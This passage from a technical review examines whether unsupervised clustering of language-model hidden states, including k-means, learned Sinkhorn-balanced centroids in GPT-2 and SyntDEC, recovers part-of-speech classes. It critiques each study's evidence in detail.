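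The author then read examples from the clusters and named them. The six first-level clusters shown are adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster splits into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups at the next level. The author found these divisions with only a textbook algorithm, using ordinary text and a model in practical use, whereas Elman had seen similar ones in an invented language of 29 words.

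The clusters also combine in a way that looks grammatical. The author searched for passages in which three neighbouring tokens came from three chosen clusters. The first cluster was always "was" and "were". The second was either verbs of constructing or what the author calls "inaugurative verbs". The third was one of three clusters, one for each of "in", "by" and "to". All six combinations returned coherent passages. Word classes should behave roughly like this, since a word's class should indicate which positions in a sentence it can fill. But clusters of a few particular words each would also produce this result, because "was", a verb of building and "by" make a familiar phrase whatever the reason for grouping them.

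These searches also show that none of the 64 clusters contains all the verbs or all the prepositions. The "was/were" cluster descends from the first-level cluster labelled "verbs", but the two groups of main verbs descend from two other first-level clusters. "In" and "by" also come from different first-level clusters. Some splitting is inevitable because there are more clusters than tags in either scheme, so this isn't a serious objection to the first reading. But the label "verbs" describes what the author saw inside one cluster, and nobody has measured how many of the verbs that cluster contains.

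Some of the later splits make little sense as grammar. When the "verbs" cluster divided in two, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves, and the author found no meaningful difference between the two. This split might be noise, or it might reflect something about the surrounding text that is hard to spot by reading examples. Other splits isolated a single word.

The preposition "in" is a more favourable case. Several of the 2,048 clusters contain it, and all of them descend from the same first-level cluster. One has "in" after a verb, another has it in medical contexts, and a third has it at the start of a sentence. The third may just reflect spelling, because capitalised "In" is usually a different token. The first two presumably contain the same token, so context must have separated them. The author takes these splits as a sign that hidden states are organised by syntax as well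 as by word and meaning. Following a verb is a syntactic property, but a medical context is a matter of topic. Since all three uses normally carry the same tag, separating them wouldn't raise purity, and it would lower the completeness part of V-measure.

### The judge test

Names that one person gives to clusters are weak evidence, so the author also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise a pattern in the clusters. The real set for each cluster has twenty short passages, each with one marked token, and the marked tokens are those closest to the cluster's centroid. The decoy set has one passage from each of twenty other clusters. Gemini has to pick the real set from the two, so guessing would succeed half the time. The author ran 500 trials at each of six levels of the tree, and another 500 with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

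The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for the autoencoder's features. With 500 trials, the sampling error is around 1.5 percentage points for the first figure and 3.5 for the second, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Accuracy was nearly perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly as the tree split into more clusters.

The author points out that the judge saw a much more selective sample of passages for clusters than for autoencoder features. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidate passages, so the judge saw the best 0.01%. The autoencoder has 65,536 features with about 39 candidates each, so the judge saw roughly the better half. Passages that activate a feature only weakly are often hard to interpret, which could by itself explain the features' lower score. Even at the deepest level of the tree, a cluster has about 5,000 candidates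 on average, some 130 times as many as a feature. A fairer test would draw the same number of candidates at random for each cluster and each feature before choosing the top twenty.

The unequal pools don't undermine the 97% in the same way, since that figure needs no comparison. But the test detects any common theme, so it cannot distinguish a cluster of determiners from a cluster of one determiner. A cluster containing only the word "the" would pass, because the judge would see twenty passages with "the" marked against twenty with assorted other words. A cluster of drug codes would pass too. The test also samples only the centre of each cluster. If 60% of a cluster's 161,000 tokens were nouns, including the twenty nearest the centroid, the judge could be right every time despite the cluster's low purity.

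Rumbelow compared clusters with sparse autoencoder features without relying on showing the best examples. She grouped hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a smaller decoder from Google, with an algorithm that adds each new vector to the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. For each of the 500 concepts in the AxBench benchmark, she chose the cluster that best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 texts without it, then tested that cluster on new texts. AxBench had already used the same rule to choose autoencoder features.

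The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Regions averaged 0.937 and autoencoder features 0.911, even though there were only 5,796 regions and over 16,000 features to choose from. The 0.937 comes from the best of ten versions Rumbelow tried, but when she represented each region by its mean, four of the five sizes scored above 0.911. These results make it more credible that simple grouping can find interpretable structure about as well as a more elaborate method.

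It is less helpful on word classes. AxBench concepts include "references to debugging processes and tools". A classifier that only counts which words occur in a text scored 0.931 after training on the labels, so a method could do very well on this benchmark by recognising particular words.

### Scores against tags

The Qwen2.5 study reports no purity, V-measure or other score against part-of-speech tags, so readers can't tell what share of the 25 million tokens fall in clusters that match a word class, or how the 64 clusters compare with Brown clustering. The Pile would be hard to score this way because it includes computer code, and pieces of code don't have obvious parts of speech. Applying the same clusters to a tagged corpus would avoid this problem.

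Researchers have also scored clusters from networks other than transformers. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict *War and Peace* one character at a time. They clustered its hidden states at the spaces between words and labelled each state with the tag of the preceding word. Their algorithm determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves out vectors that don't fit any cluster.

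One of the 70 clusters contained 89.9% of the modal verbs, such as "will", "could" and "might", and about 80% of its members were modals once the researchers allowed for tagging errors. Every word in another cluster, which included "asked" and "replied", was a past-tense verb, but the cluster contained only 4.5% of the past-tense verbs in the text. Some clusters contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" that is short for "is", so the hidden states distinguished two uses of the same characters. But 71% of the clusters either contained only one or two words or depended on the preceding punctuation. The network had evidently learned some grammar, but most of the clusters were not word classes.

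The main tag scores for plain k-means on a transformer come from Gupta and colleagues in 2022. They used about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 tags and set the number of clusters to 45. For each word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces and then averaged over the model's layers.

| Method | Purity with 45 tags |
|---|---|
| k-means on multilingual BERT | 72.4% |
| k-means on English BERT | 69.1% |
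| Brown clustering | 65.6% |
| Best specialised system in their comparison | 80.8% |

Putting every word in a single cluster would score about 14% on this text, so k-means on multilingual BERT closes about 68% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. That is a lot of agreement for an algorithm given neither labels nor the words themselves. Some of the remaining errors are minor, such as the confusion Gupta and colleagues mention between singular and plural nouns, which have separate Penn tags but are usually considered one part of speech.

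The advantage over Brown clustering is smaller than it looks, because Christodoulopoulos and colleagues measured Brown clustering at about 68%, not 65.6%, on *Wall Street Journal* text with the same number of clusters. Multilingual BERT beats that by about four points and English BERT by about one. The English BERT score also comes from a table of "oracle" results, which usually means the researchers used the labels to choose the best outcome. This probably made little difference for k-means, because k-means on multilingual BERT has the same score in this table as in the main one.

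Gupta and colleagues treat k-means as a baseline that "does not perform well", and they get higher purity by transforming the vectors. They don't report a V-measure for k-means, so it's unclear whether the 45 clusters resemble 45 classes or whether several clusters share the common tags. Their comparison also includes a 2012 system by Yatbaz, Sert and Yuret, which puts all tokens of a word in the same class and uses some hand-written spelling rules. That system reached 80.2%, so a purity of 72% doesn't require hidden states that distinguish between uses of a word.

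A decoder might also score differently because it reads only the words before a token, while BERT reads those on both sides. At the start of a text, "Play" is a verb in "Play the piano" and a noun in "Play stopped at six", but a decoder computes the same hidden state for it in both, because nothing before it differs. Clustering those hidden states therefore can't give the two tokens different tags. Earlier words usually help, and cases this clear are rare, but they limit a decoder's score in a way that doesn't apply to BERT.

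No study from 2025 or 2026 was found that scores k-means clusters of a decoder's hidden states against part-of-speech tags, though one may well exist. The closest is *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma* through LLaMA-3-8B and, for each layer, trained 2,000 vectors so that every hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction as one of them. These vectors serve as centroids, though they come from gradient descent rather than k-means. The researchers then tagged the text automatically and calculated how strongly each centroid's activity correlated with each Penn tag.

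For some tags they found a very strong correlation with at least one centroid, mostly in earlier layers. They single out possessive nouns as having their own centroid. The Penn scheme has no tag for possessive nouns, so they presumably mean its tag for the possessive ending, which in practice covers "'s" and a bare apostrophe. A centroid for that tag is as good an example of a cluster for a particular word as of one for a word class.

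Correlation with the best single centroid also favours small closed classes. Suppose nouns are 13% of the tokens, and a cluster contains only nouns but just 2% of all the nouns. Its purity is perfect, but if membership is treated as yes or no, its correlation with the noun tag is only about 0.13. With 2,000 centroids, the nouns are very likely to be spread over many of them. A low correlation for nouns would therefore not be evidence against the first reading, and a high correlation for "'s" does little to support it. Purity and recall for all 2,000 clusters together would be much more informative.

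*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) does use k-means on a decoder, OLMoE-1B-7B, but on its output embeddings, the fixed vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. Most of the clusters form a syntactic or semantic group. Examples include three-digit numbers with 50 clusters, economic terms with 1,000, and words for bees with 5,000. The paper doesn't score the clusters against part-of-speech tags either, and since each word type has a single vector, the clusters can't separate its uses.

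### The same classes without a transformer

If word classes arise because similar words tend to follow their members, they should also appear in other networks that learn to predict text. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, tested this with a network that takes a single word as input, with no context at all. It predicts which words will come later, giving more weight to nearer ones. For a word $s$ and a possible later word $s'$, the quantity it learns is

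$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1}=s') \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

This is called a successor representation, a term from reinforcement learning. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the word at position $t+1$ is $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls how much weight later words get. With $\gamma$ = 0.2, the next word gets 80% of the total weight and the one after it gets 16%. With $\gamma$ = 0.8, these shares are 20% and 16%, and much of the weight falls on words further away.

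The researchers trained the network on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 20,000. They then took the 200 most frequent words in each of three classes (nouns, verbs and adjectives) and clustered the network's predictions for each word, combining many k-means runs into one result. With three clusters and $\gamma$ = 0.2, one was 89% adjectives, one 91% verbs and one 85% nouns. Each had about 200 words, so each cluster also contained most of its class, which the Qwen2.5 examples can't establish. The adjusted Rand index was 0.66 and the V-measure was 0.59 (they call it normalised mutual information, but the formula is the same).

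The match was weaker with a fuller set of words. For 1,377 words in 13 classes, the adjusted Rand index peaked at about 0.4, with 12 to 14 clusters. One cluster mixed subordinating conjunctions such as "that" and "whether" with verbs such as "said" and "believed". Another mixed prepositions with past participles. One would expect the first mixture from a network that learns what comes next, because a clause often follows both "whether" and "said".

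Agreement with the tags also fell as $\gamma$ increased and the network looked further ahead. This is consistent with the work of Brown and colleagues, who got topical groups from a wide window.

Immertreu and colleagues also plotted the words before training and saw no arrangement by part of speech. Tony Plate's objection to Elman's averages doesn't apply, because this network doesn't take the preceding words as input. Before training, it has no information about how a word is used, so the word classes must have come from the training text.

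That text did contain some part-of-speech labels, however. The researchers used an automatic tagger to replace words outside the 20,000-word vocabulary with markers such as UNK_NOUN and UNK_VERB. When a rare noun followed "large", for example, the network learned to predict the noun marker after "large". The researchers clustered these predictions, so words often followed by rare nouns would have looked similar partly because of the markers. The markers probably sharpened the classes without creating them, since Brown clustering finds similar groups without labels. Retraining the network with a single marker for all unknown words would show how much the part-of-speech markers contributed.

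The sample also made the task easier than clustering running text. It had equal numbers of frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives, and each word had only its most common tag. The vectors were the network's predictions rather than its hidden states, so they left out information that the network holds but doesn't express in its output, which could have obscured the word classes.

Even so, the result is further evidence, after Brown clustering, that these classes don't depend on a transformer's architecture. This supports the first reading, because k-means is more likely to find a pattern that dominates the training data than one that takes a sophisticated model to extract. It also makes noun and verb clusters in Qwen2.5 less informative about how that model handles grammar. Immertreu's network uses the same vector for "may" as a month and as a modal verb, yet about 88% of its nouns, verbs and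 adjectives ended up in a cluster dominated by their own class.

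## Learned centroids and the question of balance

In k-means, a centroid is the mean of its cluster. A learned centroid is a vector that gradient descent adjusts during training, like any other weight in a network. If the training goal is to predict text, the resulting groups should reflect distinctions that help with prediction, and these may not be the ones that account for most of the distance between hidden states.

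In *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping* (first released as *Why Attend to Everything? Focus is the Key*), Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained centroids of this kind inside GPT-2 and labeled the resulting groups punctuation, determiners, prepositions and so on. These groups look closer to a list of parts of speech than the clusters in Qwen2.5 do. They are also nearly equal in size, but the method forces this, which affects both how to interpret the sizes and which words are grouped together.

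The researchers developed Focus to reduce the computation that attention requires, not to study grammar. Attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. In GPT-2, each token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Focus leaves attention between nearby tokens unchanged (within 128 positions by default) and weakens attention between distant tokens unless they belong to the same group.

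### From scores to groups

Focus gives each attention layer a trained matrix $W$ and $K$ centroids $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Token $i$ has a score for each group, which is the dot product of its transformed hidden state with that group's centroid. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ik} = (W h_i)\cdot c_k \qquad\qquad g_{ik} = \frac{e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{s_{il}/\tau}}$$

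The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest-scoring groups. If a token scores 0.5 for one of two groups and 0.3 for the other, its weights are 0.88 and 0.12 with $\tau$ = 0.1, but 0.60 and 0.40 with $\tau$ = 0.5.

The affinity of two tokens is the dot product of their weights, $g_i \cdot g_j$. It is close to 1 if both tokens have nearly all their weight on the same group, and close to 0 if their weight is mostly on different groups. A low affinity reduces the attention between two distant tokens. This changes the model's predictions, so gradient descent on the prediction error can adjust $W$ and the centroids.

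Training can easily undo the grouping. If all tokens join one group, every distant pair has a high affinity and the model reverts to ordinary attention, which usually lowers the training error. In one run with eight groups, the largest held 32% of the tokens after 200 steps and 97% after 600, even though Yao and colleagues had added a penalty for uneven group sizes.

Their solution was Sinkhorn normalisation, which replaces the softmax:

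1. Compute $e^{s_{ik}/\tau}$ for every token and group.
2. Divide each group's weights by their total over all tokens, so that every group has the same total.
3. Divide each token's weights by their total over all groups, so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (ten rounds by default).

Step 3 upsets the equality that step 2 created, but by less each time. For example, three nouns might start with weights of 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B, and one determiner with 0.1 for group A and 0.9 for group B.

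| Round | Each noun (A / B) | Determiner (A / B) | Total of A | Total of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.79 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| Limit | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Group A started with too much weight, so every token's weight in that group falls. The nouns' group assignments become less certain and the determiner's becomes more certain, although the words themselves have not changed.

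The totals are now equal, but all three nouns still have more weight on A than on B, so assigning each token to the group where its weight is larger would give groups of three and one. Sinkhorn normalisation cannot separate nouns with identical scores, but real nouns have different scores. If the three nouns start with weights of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 for A, they end at about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.42. The third noun is now grouped with the determiner, although its starting weight for A was four times its weight for B.

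Yao and colleagues equalise the totals within each passage, so a token's group also depends on the other words in the passage, including later ones. With two nouns and two determiners at the original starting weights, the totals are already equal, so the nouns stay at 0.90. Adding nouns to a passage can therefore move a noun out of its group even if its hidden state does not change.

*Few-Example Clustering via Contrastive Learning* (2022) defines a version of k-means with the same constraint. It finds weights $p_{ij}$ and centroids $c_j$ that solve

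$$\min_{p,\,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\, d(x_i, c_j) - \gamma H(p) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j} p_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_{i} p_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and a larger $\gamma$ spreads each token over more clusters, much as a higher temperature does. The first condition gives every token the same total weight, and the second does the same for every cluster. Ordinary k-means lacks the second condition, so its clusters can be any size. Focus keeps both conditions but trains the centroids to reduce prediction error instead of distance.

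### The groups in GPT-2

With eight groups and $\tau$ = 0.1, Yao and colleagues report group sizes of 10–16% and a mean assignment confidence of 0.89, which is presumably the average of each token's largest weight. They describe six of the groups.

| Their label | Most common tokens, with counts | Total listed |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation (96% pure) | comma (55), full stop (24), dash (7), semicolon (4) | 90 |
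| Determiners | "the" (38), "a" (14), "this" (5), "my" (3) | 60 |
| Prepositions | "to" (14), "of" (14), "in" (13), "for" (5), "from" (5) | 51 |
| Connectives | "who" (7), "which" (7), "and" (6), "but" (5) | 25 |
| Verbs and pronouns | "have" (6), "are" (5), "is" (4), "I" (4), "they" (4) | 23 |
| Content words and nouns | "Nature", "freedom", "Land", "sense", "home", "walks" | no counts |

The model is the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the text comes from PG-19, a collection of old books. The researchers first trained only $W$ and the centroids, with all of GPT-2's own weights frozen, then fine-tuned everything for another 2,000 steps. They report that the categories formed in the first stage and persisted through the second. If so, GPT-2's hidden states already contained the information needed to form the categories, though the trained matrix $W$ selected it.

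The paper leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge the match with parts of speech. It doesn't state which layer the six groups come from. GPT-2 has twelve layers, each with its own eight centroids, so the paper describes only six groups out of 96. It also doesn't describe the other two groups from the same set, which hold 10–16% of the tokens each, or between a fifth and a third together.

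The number of tokens inspected is also missing, but the counts suggest a very small sample, probably a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. In that case the smallest group would have about 102 tokens. The listed determiners would make up at most 59% of their group, the prepositions 50%, the connectives 25%, and the verbs and pronouns 23%. The rest of each group could be rarer words of the same kinds or something else.

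The only purity figure is the 96% for punctuation. The paper mentions no tagger or tag set and doesn't explain how the researchers computed it. Punctuation is easy to recognise by eye, so the figure is probably right for the tokens they looked at, but it doesn't indicate how pure the other groups are. It also doesn't measure recall, because some commas may be in the two missing groups.

The labels are also broader than either standard tag set allows. Neither set counts "my" as a determiner, and Penn tags "to" separately, which would rule out 14 of the 51 listed "prepositions". More than half of the listed connectives are "who" or "which", and the rest are conjunctions. The English treebank of Universal Dependencies tags "which" as a pronoun in 390 of 420 cases.

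The "verbs" are mostly auxiliaries. In the same treebank, Universal Dependencies tags forms of "be" as auxiliaries 9,036 times and as main verbs 463 times, while forms of "have" are split about equally between the two tags. The list has no ordinary verbs such as "say" or "go". The only other possible verb is "walks", which is in the content group and could also be a noun. So the table is fairly good evidence of groups for punctuation and a few closed classes, but almost no evidence of a group for verbs.

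### Where the balance comes from

The even group sizes mostly result from Sinkhorn normalisation. Eight equal groups would each have 12.5% of the tokens, and any set of sizes between 10% and 16% scores at least 0.98 on the entropy measure of balance. *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Node Classification with Self-Supervised Graph Clustering* (2025), which applies the same procedure to graphs, explains that this entropy is close to its maximum because of the constraint.

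Yao and colleagues provide direct evidence of this for GPT-2, since they varied only the number of rounds. The group sizes below come from the stage in which GPT-2's own weights were frozen.

| Sinkhorn rounds | Largest group | Perplexity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 29.9 |
| 5 | 69% | 30.2 |
| 10 | 21% | 30.3 |
| 20 | 14% | 30.2 |

The eight equal groups disappear when the calculation stops early, which suggests that English doesn't naturally fall into them. Balance doesn't help prediction here either, as perplexity is slightly better when nearly all tokens are in one group.

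Even the 10–16% range seems to be a favourable measurement. The default setting appears four times in these experiments, once for each parameter varied, and each time the largest group has between 21% and 26% of the tokens, about twice an equal share. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the random start or from measuring on different text.

The confidence of 0.89 also depends partly on the chosen settings. At a temperature of 0.5 it drops to 0.14, barely above the 0.125 that a token would have if it belonged equally to all eight groups. At 0.05, the largest group grows to 68% after ten rounds. The researchers picked 0.1 because it gives decisive assignments and fairly even groups, and they added a small penalty during centroid training that encourages decisive assignments. Neither property can therefore count as a discovery about GPT-2.

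Forcing the groups to be the same size matters because some parts of speech are more common than others. The next table compares the shares of classes in the English treebank from Universal Dependencies with an equal share of 12.5%.

| Class | Share of tokens | Number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Common and proper nouns | about 23.5% | 1.9 |
| Common nouns only | 17% | 1.4 |
| Punctuation | 12% | 0.9 |
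| Verbs, without auxiliaries | 11% | 0.9 |
| Pronouns | 9% | 0.7 |
| Determiners | less than pronouns | under 0.75 |
| Prepositions and other adpositions | less than pronouns | under 0.75 |

If the groups are equal in size, one group can hold at most 74% of the common nouns, or 53% of all nouns when the 16,571 proper nouns in the Universal Dependencies count are included. The two groups missing from the paper may well contain many of the remaining nouns.

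Small classes have the opposite problem, because they cannot fill an equal group and tokens from other classes must make up the rest. A group containing every determiner in the text would still be less than 75% pure. Punctuation comes closest to filling one group exactly, with 29,767 tokens in the Universal Dependencies count, and it is the only class for which the paper gives a purity. This may be a coincidence, but equal groups suit some classes better than others.

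These comparisons are approximate because the treebank contains modern web text rather than old books, and its counts are of words rather than GPT-2 tokens. GPT-2 splits many rare words into several tokens, which probably makes nouns an even larger share of the total.

The problem predates learned centroids. The standard training method for hidden Markov models, which Johnson used, also produced categories of roughly equal size. It only tended towards equal sizes, however, while Focus requires them.

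*Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* (2020), which also uses Sinkhorn normalisation, calls equal clusters too constraining in practice because real datasets are so uneven. Still, *P$^2$OT* (2024) notes that methods that train a network and its clusters together often push cluster sizes towards equality to avoid degenerate solutions, such as the collapse into one group seen here.

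### Determiners and prepositions

Yao and colleagues point out that determiners and prepositions have separate groups. Standard part-of-speech tagging also separates them, so the groups don't improve on it here. Universal Dependencies' *UD English PUD* tags determiners as DET and prepositions as ADP, and the Penn Treebank also gives them different tags. Yao and colleagues are mistaken in saying that traditional tagging combines the two as "function words", which is a broader term for closed-class words.

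The researchers attribute the separation to different roles in attention, with determiners pointing to their noun and prepositions linking phrases across a distance. The claim about determiners doesn't fit the method, because a GPT-2 token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "the" can't attend to a noun that comes after it. The noun can attend back to "the", but the two are almost always close together, and the groups have no effect at short distances. Over long distances, a determiner group mainly lets determiners attend to other determiners.

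Group size may be a simpler explanation. The nine determiners and prepositions in the table account for 111 tokens, and an equal share of the 1,024 tokens is 128. Adding "an", "that", "with", "by", "on" and the other determiners and prepositions would probably take a joint group over 128, so Sinkhorn normalisation would have to move some of them out.

The paper's own comparison with k-means is consistent with this. Determiners and prepositions shared a cluster when nothing forced the clusters to be equal in size. The researchers ran k-means with eight clusters on GPT-2's hidden states at layer 11. They describe one cluster as 61% determiners and prepositions, another as 62% pronouns and verbs, and a third as 49% punctuation. They found no structure at layer 0.

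The constraint, the trained matrix, or both together could explain the split. Plain k-means uses all 768 coordinates of the hidden state, while Focus can use its trained matrix to ignore differences that don't matter.

Yao and colleagues conclude from k-means that the grouping is a property of GPT-2's representations and not of their training procedure. That seems partly right. Punctuation is about 12% of an English text, so a cluster that is 49% punctuation is well above chance. But 49% is far below the 96% they report for Focus, and too low to call the cluster a punctuation class. The k-means result supports the claim that hidden states contain some information about word class, but it doesn't show that these particular eight groups were already present in them.

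### Why the members still matter

Defenders of the result can reasonably reply that a constraint on group size doesn't determine which tokens go together. In the example with three nouns and a determiner, a noun's odds of being in A rather than B are 81 times the determiner's both before and after Sinkhorn normalisation. The normalisation moves the boundary between groups, but it never changes which of two tokens is more likely to be in A.

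A random division into eight equal groups would satisfy the constraint perfectly, and each group would be about 12% punctuation. Getting 96% in one group requires information about the tokens, which must come from the hidden states and the trained matrix. The same is true of a group whose most common members are "to", "of", "in", "for" and "from". Testing whether GPT-2 had to learn anything for this to happen requires a control with random weights.

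Some independent evidence also suggests that learned assignments pick up parts of speech. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to one or a few of many subnetworks, the experts. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, studied six such models and found that experts specialise in certain parts of speech and that a token's path through the experts predicts its tag with high accuracy. Like a probe's accuracy, this is evidence that the paths carry information about word class, but it doesn't establish that any single expert handles one class and most of its members.

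Forcing clusters to be equal in size may also do less damage than the treebank figures suggest. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) tested Sinkhorn normalisation on a dataset with 5,000 images per class, then removed 10% of the images from one class, 20% from the next, and so on. The gap between this method and training with labels got slightly smaller, and the same happened when k-means replaced Sinkhorn. However, the experiment measured how well the trained network performed, and a network can learn useful features even when a large class is split between two clusters. Such a split is a bigger problem for a claim to have found the class of nouns.

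The Focus paper's examples of long-range attention add little to the reply. Yao and colleagues note that "Henry" and "Walker" share a group though they are 754 tokens apart, as do "When" and "since", which are 388 apart. With eight equal groups, about one pair of tokens in eight shares a group, so a passage of 1,024 tokens has around 65,000 such pairs from which to choose good examples.

The number of groups matters more. The researchers report clean linguistic categories with eight groups, rough ones with four, and no discernible pattern with two. Yet two groups gave the best perplexity, 29.4 compared with 30.0 for eight. The difference is small, but it goes against the idea that groups resembling word classes are better for prediction.

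### Tests that would settle it

Removing Sinkhorn normalisation from a trained model, the most obvious test, wouldn't work well. Run to its limit, the normalisation cancels any constant added to every token's score for one group, so training has little reason to keep those constants sensible. Without it, one group might receive almost every token just because of its constant. Running ordinary k-means on the transformed hidden states, $W h_i$, would avoid this problem. If determiners and prepositions still formed separate clusters, their separation would be due to the trained matrix, and if they merged, the size constraint would be the likelier cause of the original separation.

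Yao and colleagues also tried a softmax with a balance penalty. With GPT-2's weights frozen, its largest group held 15.0% of the tokens, compared with 14.6% for Sinkhorn. The largest group grew to 99.4% only when they fine-tuned the whole model. Listing the most common tokens in the softmax groups before this collapse would show whether the same categories appear under a different, softer push towards equal sizes.

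A second test would give the groups unequal target sizes. Step 2 can scale each group to any total, and *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* describes how to choose which cluster gets which size during training. If one group could hold 24% of the tokens and nouns filled it, that would mean the equal sizes had split them. If the large group filled with a mixture of nouns and verbs, the problem would lie in the hidden states or the training goal. Copying the target sizes from a treebank would give the method some information about the tags, so it would be better to try several generic sets of sizes, such as sizes that shrink steadily from one group to the next.

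Both tests would need several random seeds, tags for all eight groups at every layer, and far more than a thousand tokens. Punctuation would probably get its own group in most runs. It is less certain that determiners would separate from prepositions, or that "have", "are" and "is" would share a group with "I" and "they". That mixed group could easily be left over from filling the other groups to their required size.

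## The view that the classes must be brought out

Probes trained on labels usually predict a word's part of speech from a hidden state much more accurately than k-means recovers it. On this view, the gap exists because k-means counts every difference between two vectors, and word class accounts for only some of those differences. A better way of comparing the vectors, still without labels, should then make the classes easier to find.

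### What the distances mix together

The rectangle used earlier to show bad starting points for k-means also illustrates this problem. Its four corners are six units apart horizontally and two vertically. Suppose the horizontal coordinate depends on the topic of the text and the vertical one on word class, with nouns at the top and verbs at the bottom. Grouping the points by topic gives $J$ = 4 and grouping them by class gives $J$ = 36, so k-means is working correctly when it returns the topics. A probe would still separate the nouns from the verbs perfectly, because it would learn from the labels to use the vertical coordinate. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by six reverses the k-means result, because $J$ is then 1 for the classes and still 4 for the topics.

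Research from 2026 gives a more detailed picture of what real hidden states mix together. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the average vector of word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha(i)$ is what all uses of the word share, and $\beta(c)$ is what all words in the class share. The last part, $\gamma(i,c)$, is whatever is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. In six pretrained transformers, the word and class parts lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, the squared distance between word $i$ in class $c$ and word $j$ in class $d$ is therefore roughly

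$$\lVert \alpha(i)-\alpha(j) \rVert^2 + \lVert \beta(c)-\beta(d) \rVert^2$$

Two different verbs differ only in the first term, while "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb differ only in the second. k-means will group hidden states by class rather than by word only if the second term is large enough compared with the first.

Houghton and colleagues found the combination part in all six models. It grew across layers and carried information about class that $\beta$ lacked. So part of what marks "walk" as a verb differs from what marks other words as verbs, and no single direction would capture all of it. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes had purely additive effects. Nearly half of the non-linear networks still developed a small combination part, which suggests that irregularities in English are not the only cause.

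Hidden states also mix grammar with meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of Penn tags, then took other sentences with that sequence and removed the component of their vectors along the average. This made sentences with matching grammar much less similar. Using the average for a different tag sequence usually had a smaller effect.

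This shows that averaging can isolate some grammatical information, but the researchers needed tag sequences to decide which sentences to average. The matched sentences also tend to share words. In one of their examples, "We must carefully observe the rules" is matched with "We can barely see the stars", so the average may partly represent "we" and "the".

A model might also handle grammar well without grouping words by class. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) compares two networks that learned a small grammar with nineteen words. Both produced valid parses for nearly all new sentences, but only one had word vectors that clustered by category. The vocabulary is tiny, but the example is enough to show that a network can parse well even when its word vectors cluster poorly.

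### How SyntDEC works

Gupta and colleagues designed SyntDEC to bring out the classes without labels. It adapts deep embedded clustering (Xie, Girshick and Farhadi, 2016), which learns to compress the data and cluster it at the same time.

The input is the same as for their k-means baseline: one vector of 768 numbers per word token, averaged over layers and word pieces. A stacked autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors through a narrow layer and reconstructs them, reduces each vector $x$ to a vector $z$ of 75 numbers and then produces an approximation $x'$ of the original. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

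$$L_{rec} = \sum_x \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

Compression alone could easily make the clusters match word classes less well. If a simple linear autoencoder had to reduce the rectangle to one number per point, it would keep the topic and discard the class, because losing the topic adds more squared error. Compression will help only if word class is among the larger patterns in the hidden states and it discards mostly irrelevant detail.

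The next stage changes the compressed vectors so that they form tighter clusters. k-means supplies the starting centroids $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, one for each tag in the tag set. Each token then gets a weight for every cluster from a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2/\nu)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}}{\sum_{j'} (1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_{j'} \rVert^2/\nu)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}}$$

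Gupta and colleagues set $\nu$ to 1, so the weight is proportional to $1/(1 + \text{distance}^2)$. With two clusters, a token at distance 1 from the first centroid and 2 from the second has weights of 0.71 and 0.29.

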